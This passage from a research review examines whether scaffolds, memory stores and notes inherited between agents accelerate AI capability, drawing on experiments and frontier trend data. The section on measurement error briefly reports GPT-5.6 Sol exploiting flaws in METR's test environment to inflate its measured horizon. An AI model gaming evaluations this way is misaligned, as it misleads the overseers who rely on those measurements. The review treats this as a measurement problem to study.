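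Even with full transcripts, Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the changed refunds, but for a different reason. It quoted the right amounts but sometimes refused to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. That might be the right decision in a real shop, so a low score doesn't always mean that memory failed.

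In Khan and Lipizzi's experiment, agents planning a trip over six turns saved up to 17 items, often repeating a requirement in different words because they could no longer see what they had already saved. They searched the store only once, at the end, and the search returned at most eight items, so duplicates crowded out other requirements. Although the store kept every item, the agents missed 18 requirements across 20 runs. When the scaffold silently rejected near-duplicates, the agents recalled all five requirements in 18 of 20 new runs.

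How a scaffold implements a design can matter more than the design itself. Mishra and Mishra first made summaries by cutting off old text, and GPT-4.1 mini never succeeded on changed facts in two of the three kinds of work. When a language model wrote the summaries instead, GPT-4.1 mini always succeeded on changed facts in both.

### Whether the benefit of memory switches on

Memory can make an abrupt difference when facts no longer fit in the context window. Khan and Lipizzi varied both the size of the window and the number of turns over which the user stated the facts. In three types of task, agents without a memory store failed exactly when the facts stretched back further than the window. This matches the theory about tasks that outgrow the window.

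Beyond that point, the benefit can grow gradually. In another experiment by Khan and Lipizzi, an agent worked through 24 security alerts, 12 of which repeated earlier ones. Before investigating an alert, the scaffold could check a store for an earlier investigation, but it had only a tenth of a second for checks in each group of six alerts. The researchers slowed the store down so that fewer checks fitted into this limit. With an instant store, the agent repeated no investigations. With a delay of 15 milliseconds per check it repeated about 1.5, and with 110 milliseconds, when no check fitted, it repeated 7.2. The agent repeated more investigations when it could check the store less often, with no sudden switch between the extremes.

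Xu and colleagues made the task harder instead. Each research question required the agent to connect a chain of facts. The table shows average scores out of 100 for chains of different lengths. "Linked notes" refers to A-Mem, a system that connects each new note to related ones.

| Memory | 3 facts | 4 facts | 5 or 6 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29 | 1 |
| Search by matching words | 81 | 56 | 43 |
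| Linked notes | 71 | 54 | 52 |

Without memory, the score collapsed on the longest chains, while with memory it declined more steadily. The researchers conclude that memory becomes more valuable as the pressure on it grows, but the lead of the best memory system in the table over no memory fell from 48 points to 27, then rose to 51. On their questions about code, scores with memory stayed roughly flat as the token budget rose from 10,000 to 500,000. The choice of memory system mattered more, and one system did worse than no memory.

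Even if an agent gets steadily better at using each note, a task that depends on several notes can seem to become possible suddenly, for the same reason that five-digit sums did.

The most direct test would give one agent a steadily growing number of useful notes while keeping the tasks the same, but none of these experiments did that. Their results can't show whether an agent's performance would rise evenly from ten notes to a thousand, level off early, or fall as old notes interfere.

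### Whether stronger models gain more from memory

If models and memory are complements, stronger models should gain more from the same notes. The evidence for this is weak. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the memory agent removed 13% of Sonnet 4.5's failures on Terminal-Bench and 15% on τ²-Bench, but only 4% and 7% for Opus 4.6, the stronger model. Khan and Lipizzi's smallest model recalled 4.8 of the five requirements with the original store, while the largest recalled 4.0. Their task was too easy to reveal much about strong models, since the maximum score was five.

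Other results favour stronger models. On BrowseComp-Plus, HyMem lowered Qwen3-32B's score to 25.3%, from 32% in a plain ReAct loop, but raised DeepSeek-V4's. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to follow HyMem's strict formats to benefit from it. On GAIA, however, the weaker Qwen3-32B gained more, rising from 11.8% to 33%, while DeepSeek-V4 gained ten points. Mishra and Mishra found no consistent pattern either. With embedding search, Sonnet 5 acted on the latest fact in 75% of customer-support tasks where facts had changed, compared with 90% for the older and smaller Haiku 4.5.

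Cheng and colleagues came closest to giving different models the same notes. They gave two other models the skills and game summaries they had built from Gemini's games. With these notes, Qwen3.6-27B's average game score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average comes from only five games, and neither model won any of them.

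## Experiments on knowledge passed between successive agents

An agent that rereads its own notes is like one person with a notebook, but human knowledge grew mainly because people read what earlier generations had written and added to it. To test whether agents can do the same, researchers replace the agent at intervals and give each new agent only what earlier agents left behind.

### Messages between players of unfamiliar games

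In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each player tried ten simple video games, with two lives in each, knowing only the controls. In one game, players had to work out that monsters were deadly and that they needed the orange key before the green block would count. After finishing a game or losing both lives, the player edited the previous player's message and passed it on. Part of each player's pay depended on how well the next player did.

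The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation won an average of about 1.5 more than the one before, so the eighth won about 50% more than the first. The improvement was fairly steady. Later players also needed fewer key presses per level, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six. One bad player did little lasting damage, because the message usually survived and the next reader could recover. Later players made slightly fewer edits, which might mean that the messages were nearly complete, but this trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

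Tessler and colleagues then compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, a chain needed about as many lives as a single person to get equally far, so eight people with two lives each learned about as much as one person with sixteen. The messages made up for replacing the player after every two lives, even though each new player restarted from the first level, but they didn't make learning faster. This evidence suggests that passing on notes helps most when a job is too long for any single learner, as many jobs are for an agent with a limited context window.

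### Texts that drift and strategies that spread

A player soon finds out if a message is wrong, but without such a test, small changes can build up from one copy to the next. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts through chains of 50 steps. At each step a model saw only the previous version and an instruction to rephrase, continue or take inspiration from it. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

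After 50 steps, these properties often differed from their values after one step, and texts that began very differently could end up alike. Looser instructions strengthened this convergence, which was stronger for toxicity than for length.

As an invented example, suppose each rewrite moves a note's length a fifth of the way towards 100 words. A 500-word note then has 420 words after one rewrite, 143 after ten and 105 after twenty. The note shrinks quickly at first, then levels off at a length that reflects what the model tends to write, regardless of what the reader needs to know. The models in the study are now old, and agents can avoid much of the problem by adding to a file instead of rewriting it.

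In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some units of a resource and the recipient gets twice as many. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stayed on, and six newcomers read their strategies before writing their own. Strategies were passed on in the same way for every model, but the results over ten generations differed. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet built up increasingly elaborate rules for rewarding generosity and punishing those who gave little. Agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash accumulated almost nothing, and those running on GPT-4o became more distrustful.

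### Checked solutions and retraining

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, combined a shared store with further training. A group of four small models, with one to four billion parameters each, repeats the following cycle:

1. A generator sets mathematics problems near the limit of what the group can solve.
2. Each model writes its own solution.
3. All the other models check it, and a single objection is enough to discard it.
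4. The models rank the accepted solutions by quality, and the best go into the shared store.
5. Once 1,024 checked solutions have accumulated, each model trains on the store.

Zhuang also ran the cycle with one part removed at a time. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science.

| Version | Accuracy | Change from the original models |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 41.5% | |
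| Full cycle | 54.8% | +13.3 points |
| No shared store | 49.6% | +8.1 |
| No retraining | 45.5% | +4.0 |
| No peer checks | 37.8% | −3.7 |

Without retraining, the store and the checks raised accuracy by only four points. This part of the gain resembles what a fixed model would get from using a notes file. Retraining without the store still raised accuracy by eight points. The separate contributions don't add up to the total because the models train on what is in the store. The checks mattered most, since without them the models ended up worse than they had started, presumably because they trained on one another's mistakes.

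Accuracy rose steadily from round to round and then plateaued. Mixed groups improved faster and plateaued at a higher level than groups of similar models, as one would expect if similar models tend to make the same mistakes. The best existing method for training a model in isolation produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

### Engram and its research digest

Engram, a system from MIT, keeps the model fixed and passes only files from one agent to the next. Its agents design algorithms for computer systems. Each one forms a hypothesis, writes code and tests it in a simulator until it decides to stop. It then saves its code, logs and scores in an archive and adds a short summary to a research digest, covering what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context window, reads the digest, and opens only the parts of the archive it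 needs.

Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, tested Engram mainly on the problem of copying a large dataset from one cloud data centre to several others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Each system they compared had ten runs of 100 simulations, using OpenAI's o3 model. Engram's best solution in each run cost $662 on average, compared with $706 for Glia, an earlier system whose agents work without sharing what they learn. Three systems that repeatedly alter a program and keep the highest-scoring versions averaged between $719 and $782.

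The researchers also removed parts of Engram to see what each contributed.

| Design | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| One agent in one context window | $902 |
| One agent, with older text summarised | $765 |
| A sequence of agents that pass on only their best code | $700 |
| Full Engram, with digest and archive | $662 |
| Published design by human experts | $626 |

Summarising old text, starting with fresh windows and passing on code accounted for $202 of the $240 difference between the single agent and full Engram. The digest and archive saved the other $38, about half of the remaining gap to the expert design. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.2, a newer model, the average fell to $622, an improvement about as large as that from the digest and archive together.

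*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a June 2026 account by one of Engram's developers, describes a run in which the digest seems to have been essential. The run began with a solution that cost $772. The next agent tried a form of mathematical optimisation instead, and the cost rose to $1,104. A follow-up attempt failed outright. A system that kept only the best scores would have dropped the idea, but the digest recorded why the agents had tried it. The next agent simplified the problem enough for the method to work, and the cost fell to $644. However, the researchers had told the agents in advance to treat the task as an optimisation problem. In one run without that hint, o3 arrived at the same approach, which surprised the researchers.

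Averaged over ten runs, the cost fell to about $700 within ten simulations and to about $660 by the end. The curve levels off later than those of Glia and the mutation systems. The cost in an individual run can still drop suddenly, much as single runs of Kolodny and colleagues' simulations rise in steps.

Engram's advantage was smaller on problems that small changes could solve. On the task of rearranging database tables so that a language model could reuse earlier computation, Engram scored 0.721, Glia 0.719 and OpenEvolve, one of the mutation systems, 0.714. Of six other problems, Engram beat the best published human design on five and OpenEvolve did so on four.

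### Agents that rewrite scaffolds

People also improved their writing systems, for example by replacing Roman numerals with place-value ones. The closest equivalent for agents is a model rewriting a scaffold. In *Meta-Harness*, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6 writes a scaffold for another model, tests it, and saves the code, the scores and a full record of each run. In the next round, it searches these files for the causes of failure and writes a new version.

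Access to the full records helped. On a task of sorting texts into categories, the best scaffold reached 56.7% during the search when the improving agent could read everything, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it also saw summaries. In Engram, by contrast, removing the summaries did more harm than removing the raw records. This may be because Engram's agents summarise work they have just done themselves, so their summaries lose less information.

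A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours, but a single test can produce ten million tokens of records. After 20 rounds, the search reached 48.6% accuracy on new texts, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed scaffold. That 7.7-point difference averages about 0.4 points per round, but progress was fastest at the start, and the search needed only four tests to match what the best rival method achieved in 60.

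The results also transferred to other models. One search used a small model to develop a scaffold that finds worked examples for olympiad mathematics. The scaffold raised the scores of that model and four others by an average of 4.7 points, though an ordinary keyword search gave 3.4 of those points.

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could improve a general-purpose scaffold. Each model started with a minimal scaffold that offered only a command line and a way to submit an answer, and revised it using 160 practice tasks. The researchers then scored the revised scaffold on 448 other tasks. The same model carried out the tasks throughout.

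| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Improved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Most of the gain came from search tasks, where the starting scaffold had no proper tools for browsing the web. Huang and colleagues had also selected tasks that respond to changes in the scaffold, so the gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller. Scores rose quickly in the early rounds, but later changes often did harm. The improved scaffolds also helped other models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. Even the best scaffold the models produced was slightly worse overall than the one people had built, so they were mostly catching up with existing practice.

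An agent that revises a scaffold over several rounds also gets several attempts at each task, and the extra attempts alone would raise its score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared scaffold revision with simple retries on the same budget in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models solved 82% of tasks at least once in five independent attempts, and 79% at least once over five rounds of scaffold revision. The best revised scaffold, used once, scored 69.7%, compared with 67.6% for the original. On tasks not used in the revision, the original and revised scaffolds both scored 63.2%.

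Revision helped much more in unfamiliar games. The 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and players score higher if they finish levels in as few moves as people need. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could rewrite its memory during play, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions. One tool it wrote compared successive frames to show what had changed. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups.

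These gains are large, and writing tools added more than memory did. But they didn't raise the best reported score, because VISTA, the scaffold with editable memory, had already achieved perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5, according to its developers.

### More reliable or able to do more

If a better scaffold only helps a model succeed more often at tasks it could already do, the gains stop once the model does those tasks reliably. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by counting the tasks a model solves in one attempt and those it solves at least once in many attempts.

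On 100 legal cases, an automatically improved scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. About 21 of those 25 points came from cases the smaller model could already solve some of the time. Over 64 attempts, the number of cases it solved at least once rose only from 53 to 56, with seven gained and four lost, while the larger model solved 60.

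A scaffold can extend what a model can do by giving it access to new information. In one case, a small change in how the agent searched produced a threshold effect. The question required a page about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the original scaffold, the agent repeated the question as its second search and never found the page in 128 attempts. With the improved scaffold, it searched for the name it had just learned and answered correctly 122 times.

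Such cases were too rare to change the overall result on hard questions. In the same set, the small model solved 71% of the hard questions at least once with the original scaffold and 71% to 73% with improved ones, while a larger model solved 78% with the original scaffold. None of the 40 scaffolds from one search lifted the small model above the larger one on those questions. The gain was bigger on hard tasks in simulated apps, from 83% to between 89% and 92%. At best, this equalled what the same model achieved by reasoning for longer.

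### Why the curves level off

Most of these curves rise quickly and then flatten. A fixed model with a fixed loss rate should produce this shape, as the note-taking workshop did. Growth accelerates only if inherited lessons lead to new ones faster than old ones disappear. In the table below, each agent adds ten lessons, and the store loses a fifth of its inherited lessons at each handover. In the last column, each inherited lesson also leads to 0.3 new ones per generation.

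| Generation | Lessons, if each agent adds ten | Lessons, if inherited ones also lead to new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 | 61 |
| 10 | 45 | 159 |
| 20 | 49 | 573 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart over the first two or three generations, so short experiments could miss an acceleration. Test scores also flatten because they can't exceed 100%.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a general version of this argument. If every round of revision raises a score that has a maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero, because their total can't exceed the initial room for improvement. They also assume that a fixed model has a ceiling that no scaffold can lift. Progress could still speed up for a while before it reaches that ceiling, because a better scaffold might let the agent make changes that were previously out of reach.

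Their own data fits the first part of the argument. When agents revised their repairs to 55 software bugs, the repairs improved very little after the first round. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code that changed also fell from one saved version to the next. But human programmers showed the same pattern before AI tools existed, so the cause of the decline is unclear. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help either. In a pool of 30 agents built on two related models, most failed on the same 42% of the bugs.

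Sustained acceleration would require each improved scaffold to make the next improvement easier. Neither *Meta-Harness* nor Huang and colleagues' experiment could show this, because the agent making the improvements always worked in the same scaffold. *HarnessOpt-Bench* tests it indirectly. Five models each improved scaffolds for four kinds of task, once while working in OpenCode and once in their own developer's coding product. OpenCode gave the better result in 11 of the 20 comparisons and the developer's product in nine. Working in a scaffold that its developer had built for it did not reliably make a model better at improving other scaffolds.

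Newer models did better. On questions about office documents, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose with each of five GPT releases, from 3% to 49%. Five Claude Opus releases ranged from 37% to 59%, with some declines from one release to the next. If this trend continues, automated scaffold work will become more valuable as models improve, even if each search still levels off.

Some newer systems allow improvements to feed back. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model rewrites the scaffold it runs in and keeps a change only if tests show it has not broken anything. These tests should lower the loss rate, much as peer checks did for Zhuang's models.

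Retraining the model as well could raise the ceiling on performance, but the two kinds of improvement can interfere with each other. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, found that simply alternating between training the model and improving its scaffold made the two less and less compatible, and performance fell. Training the model to do both jobs in a coordinated way worked better than improving either the weights or the scaffold alone.

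## The record of deployed agents and of the capability frontier

In most of these experiments, a better scaffold or inherited notes brought an agent to a level that another system had already reached. A jump at the frontier would have to appear in the best available systems, which several organisations have tracked for two years or more.

### A gap that opened and then narrowed

The most direct comparison is in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government body published in December 2025. It plots two lines for SWE-bench, the test of fixing real software bugs. One line follows the strongest model at each date in a simple ReAct scaffold. The other follows the strongest model in the best scaffold that anyone outside the institute had built by then. The lines were furthest apart in late 2024, when the better scaffold gave "an almost 40% increase in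 average success rate". (The phrase could describe a rise from 40% to nearly 56% or one from 20% to nearly 60%.)

The institute adds that even the newest model in the simple scaffold had never matched the best agent of the previous generation. Good scaffolds therefore improved agents more than a new generation of models did. This is the best evidence in the public record that scaffolds made a large difference at the frontier.

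Scaffolds speed up the frontier only while the gap between the best agent's score and the simple scaffold's score is growing, so a large gap is not in itself a jump. Suppose that in one year the simple scaffold's score rises from 20% to 30% and the gap grows from 5 points to 35. The best agent then gains 40 points, 30 of them from scaffolds. If the next year the simple scaffold reaches 65% and the gap shrinks to 10 points, the best agent gains only 10 more, all from better models. By this measure, scaffolds could have sped up the frontier until late 2024, but not while the gap was closing.

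The institute's most recent tests showed signs of convergence, and it offers three possible reasons. Scaffolds may have become less effective, the benchmark may be running out of unsolved tasks, or scaffold developers may need time to catch up with each new model. The shortage of unsolved tasks must explain part of the convergence, because a stronger model leaves fewer failures for a scaffold to fix. The time developers need to catch up would matter more as model releases come closer together. The institute does not choose between these explanations, and it thinks scaffolds may still be a key factor in advancing the frontier.

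It also promised regular new editions, but in October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's home page still linked to the first, which covers models released up to October 2025.

### Time horizons and release dates

METR's time horizons cover a later period, and we can compare their dates with the releases of memory tools. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, the same day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI released a command-line version of Codex in April, alongside its o3 model. Anthropic gave developers a memory tool in September and in October added Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions and programs that an agent can open when needed.

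The table takes the horizons up to Opus 4.5 from METR's January 2026 estimates and the horizon for Opus 4.6 from Cotra. For the latest point, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one work week, or 40 hours. The third column divides the days between two releases by the number of doublings in the horizon between them.

| Model | 50% horizon | Days per doubling since the row above | Scaffold and memory releases |
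|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 minutes | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 80 | Claude Code preview, same day |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours | 50 | Codex command-line tool, same day |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 137 | Claude Code general release, May |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 188 | Memory tool, September; Agent Skills, October |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 62 | |
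| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 40 hours | About 120 | Updated Codex, same day |

The line does not clearly break at any of these releases. It rose fastest right after the preview of Claude Code, but o3, a rival company's model, set the new record. It rose most slowly during the period when the memory tool and Agent Skills came out.

Single rows are too noisy to be strong evidence for or against a sudden jump. METR's 95% interval for o3's time horizon runs from 74 to 201 minutes. Even if the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were exact, the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from 29 to 169 days. (The true range is narrower, because METR tests every model on much the same tasks and the errors tend to be correlated.) Corrections also change the estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first put Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then corrected an analysis error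 and lowered the estimate to 12. At 89 days per doubling, that difference equals more than three weeks of progress.

Cheating is another source of error in measured horizons. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold, so its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. METR (2026) believes the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model does this. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the cheating as success would have raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at the same rate. A scaffold could therefore change the measured horizon by the equivalent of weeks of progress without changing the agent's real ability.

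Over longer periods the errors matter less, and growth does speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January estimates, describes a rise from about 3.3 times a year to about ten times a year. The change dates from 2024, before any of the products in the table. The essay links it to spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when Faisal gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth per year.

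The dates fit reinforcement learning well, since OpenAI previewed o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024. But the institute's gap between scaffolds was also widest in 2024, so the dates alone can't rule out scaffolds as a contributing cause.

Cotra's forecasts show that progress can surprise an expert without a sudden jump. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in early September. Yet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra the horizon doubled every 105 days on average, somewhat slower than in the nine months before. Cotra had started from the older, slower trend and adjusted it upwards too little.

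The last point also comes from a different test, because Kinniment and colleagues extended the task set in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as much longer and more open-ended. One of them was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Even so, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. There were too few grades to tell whether that rise was smooth.

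### A record with the scaffold held fixed

The UK AI Security Institute also tracks how well models find and exploit security weaknesses. In these tests, it gives every model the same simple scaffold and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so any change in the trend must come from the models rather than from better scaffolds.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above even the faster trend. The institute could not yet tell whether these results were an isolated departure from the trend or the start of a steeper one.

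This is the clearest candidate for a jump in any of these records, and it happened without a change in the scaffold. Its size is hard to estimate because the set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The institute compared its trend with METR's, which doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period at the same 80% success rate. Only METR's trend includes any gains from better scaffolds. METR's rate implies growth of about 7.2 times a year, and the institute's implies about 5.9 times. This difference may mean nothing, because the tasks are different and leaving out a single model can shift the institute's doubling time to anything between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But if better scaffolds had driven most of the progress, the institute's trend should have risen far more slowly than METR's.

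The same model can also improve between releases. The institute tests agents on two simulated company networks, and no model had completed an attack on the second until a later version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts. Someone who didn't know the version had changed might have attributed the improvement to the scaffold.

A fixed scaffold can also become more useful over time. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models worked with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and a compaction tool kept track of their history when it outgrew the context window. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older models did with the same type of scaffold. Compaction already existed, but it helped more once models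 could stay on track during long tasks. A memory feature may therefore produce most of its gains well after it first appears, with a new model as the immediate cause.

### New models and new scaffolds arrive together

Developers usually change the model and the scaffold at the same time. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it updated the Codex scaffold on the same day to make agents faster at operating a computer. On one benchmark of web tasks, GPT-6 Astra with the updated scaffold finished 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had in the existing product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the speedup to both the model's efficiency and the new scaffold, but doesn't report how much each contributed.

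Suppose the old model in the old scaffold completes 40% of a set of tasks, and the new model in the new scaffold completes 64%. Very different histories could produce these two scores, so the scores alone don't show which one occurred.

| Combination | If the scaffold did most | If the model did most | If the pairing did most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old scaffold | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Old model, new scaffold | 60% | 44% | 42% |
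| New model, old scaffold | 44% | 60% | 42% |
| New model, new scaffold | 64% | 64% | 64% |

The public sees only the first and last rows. The last column is plausible because developers train models on the kind of work their own scaffolds set up. OpenAI has described several versions of GPT-5 as optimised for Codex and similar environments. A model that has learned to keep a plan in a file and reread it after its context window fills up needs both the training and the file. There is then no single answer to how much of the gain comes from each, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided into a share from its width and a share from its height.

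Evaluators sometimes fill in one of the middle rows. In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's own scaffold and in Codex, the product for which OpenAI had built the model. The horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold and under an hour in Codex. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also did worse than METR's. The runs used slightly different sets of tasks, and METR suspects that Codex is designed for another way of working. Still, the model did better in METR's scaffold than in the one it was trained for, so its pairing with Codex was not hiding a large gain. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5 did about equally well in a year-old Claude Code, which fills in another cell and also favours the middle column.

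OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any internal tools or techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR did not independently verify this. If it is true, OpenAI was not withholding a much better scaffold at the time.

### What the companies report about their own pace

AI companies can see more of this than outsiders can. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon did score above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

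A steady index is evidence against a jump from any cause, including scaffolds, unless the company tests every model in the same scaffold. In that case the index would not show jumps caused by scaffolds. The company's account has also changed since then. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

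Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different breakdown in December, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. A forecaster who overestimates the computing power behind a model will underestimate the contribution of everything else, including scaffolds. Even with correct figures, subtracting the contribution of computing power would leave the gains from better data and training methods mixed with any from scaffolds.

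METR estimated that capability progress at Anthropic became twice as fast, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, dates the speed-up from October 2025 and adds that METR thinks most of it probably came from AI doing research.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways to test whether it showed a jump or a change of slope. dprkay suspected a substantial jump with Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic's staff began using it. This fitted the data well if the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, which is compatible with dprkay's reading. In either version, the possible jump coincides with a bigger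 model, as it does in the institute's record of cyber tasks.

Scaffolds could still have helped accelerate the trend indirectly. An AI that does research works as an agent, and it could hardly run an experiment without files, tools and notes. If better scaffolds made these agents more productive, the benefit would come months later in the next model's weights and would appear in the public record as progress in models.

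The latest releases are within four points of each other on the same index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164.

Agents do much worse on OpenAI's and Google's own work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside the two companies with time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. These agents presumably had the newest scaffolds and plenty of company documents to read, so external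 memory ought to help them here. The figures rule out a jump on the scale of the extrapolations, but not a useful gain.

### Claude Code as a turning point

Thompson considers but rejects the argument that AGI arrived in early 2025 in the form of Claude Code. If the launch had been a turning point for the frontier, the horizon should have risen faster afterwards. It doubled every 80 days in the nine months before the launch, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 113 days in the nine months after, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. The 80-day figure is uncertain because the interval for GPT-4o's horizon runs from 3 to 10 minutes, but even a 10-minute horizon would give a doubling time of 111 days, about the same as after the launch.

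METR measured most of these models in its own scaffolds, so the chart would leave out any gain from Claude Code. But when METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, it found no gain that it could distinguish from chance. A 50% improvement could go undetected in these data, but a fourfold one would have been hard to miss, because it would have raised the one-hour horizon of February 2025 to a level that no model on the chart passed until Opus 4.5 in November.

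Many programmers felt a step change when Opus 4.5 came out alongside a major update to Claude Code. Yet the model's measured time horizon was, if anything, slightly below the trend. Extrapolating from GPT-5 gives a horizon of 8.3 hours by that date if horizons double every 89 days, or 6.4 hours if they double every 131 days, but Opus 4.5 measured 5.3 hours. Agents may have crossed a threshold of reliability that made them worth handing a job to. Users may also have noticed something that METR's self-contained tasks don't measure, such as how well an agent follows a project from one day to the next.

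In mid-2026 Thompson had started so many software projects that he lost track of them, so he built an agent to record what was active, what was waiting and what came next. He then made a similar system for an assistant who manages his house, and calls the effect transformational. By then Claude Code had been out for more than a year and models were much better. His experience is good evidence that external memory can quickly change how one person works, but it can't show that agents in general had become more capable that month, because he was starting from no system at all.

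### Half a million lines in eleven days

Large single projects raise the same difficulty. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and Claude rewrote it in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

The scaffold was indispensable because the old program, at roughly ten tokens a line, comes to more than five million tokens, several times the size of a million-token context window. The model could only have worked on one part at a time, with the rest in files. A rewrite also has an unusual advantage, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. An agent that can run both programs can check its work without relying on its memory of the code.

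Scaffolds that open files and run programs had existed for years before the 2026 rewrite, so they cannot by themselves explain why it succeeded. Both the models and the software that coordinates them had improved. To find out which mattered more, someone would have to give the same job to a year-old model in the new scaffold and to the new model in a year-old scaffold, but nobody has a commercial reason to repeat a finished rewrite. Failed rewrites also get fewer write-ups, so one success is a poor guide to how often such projects work.

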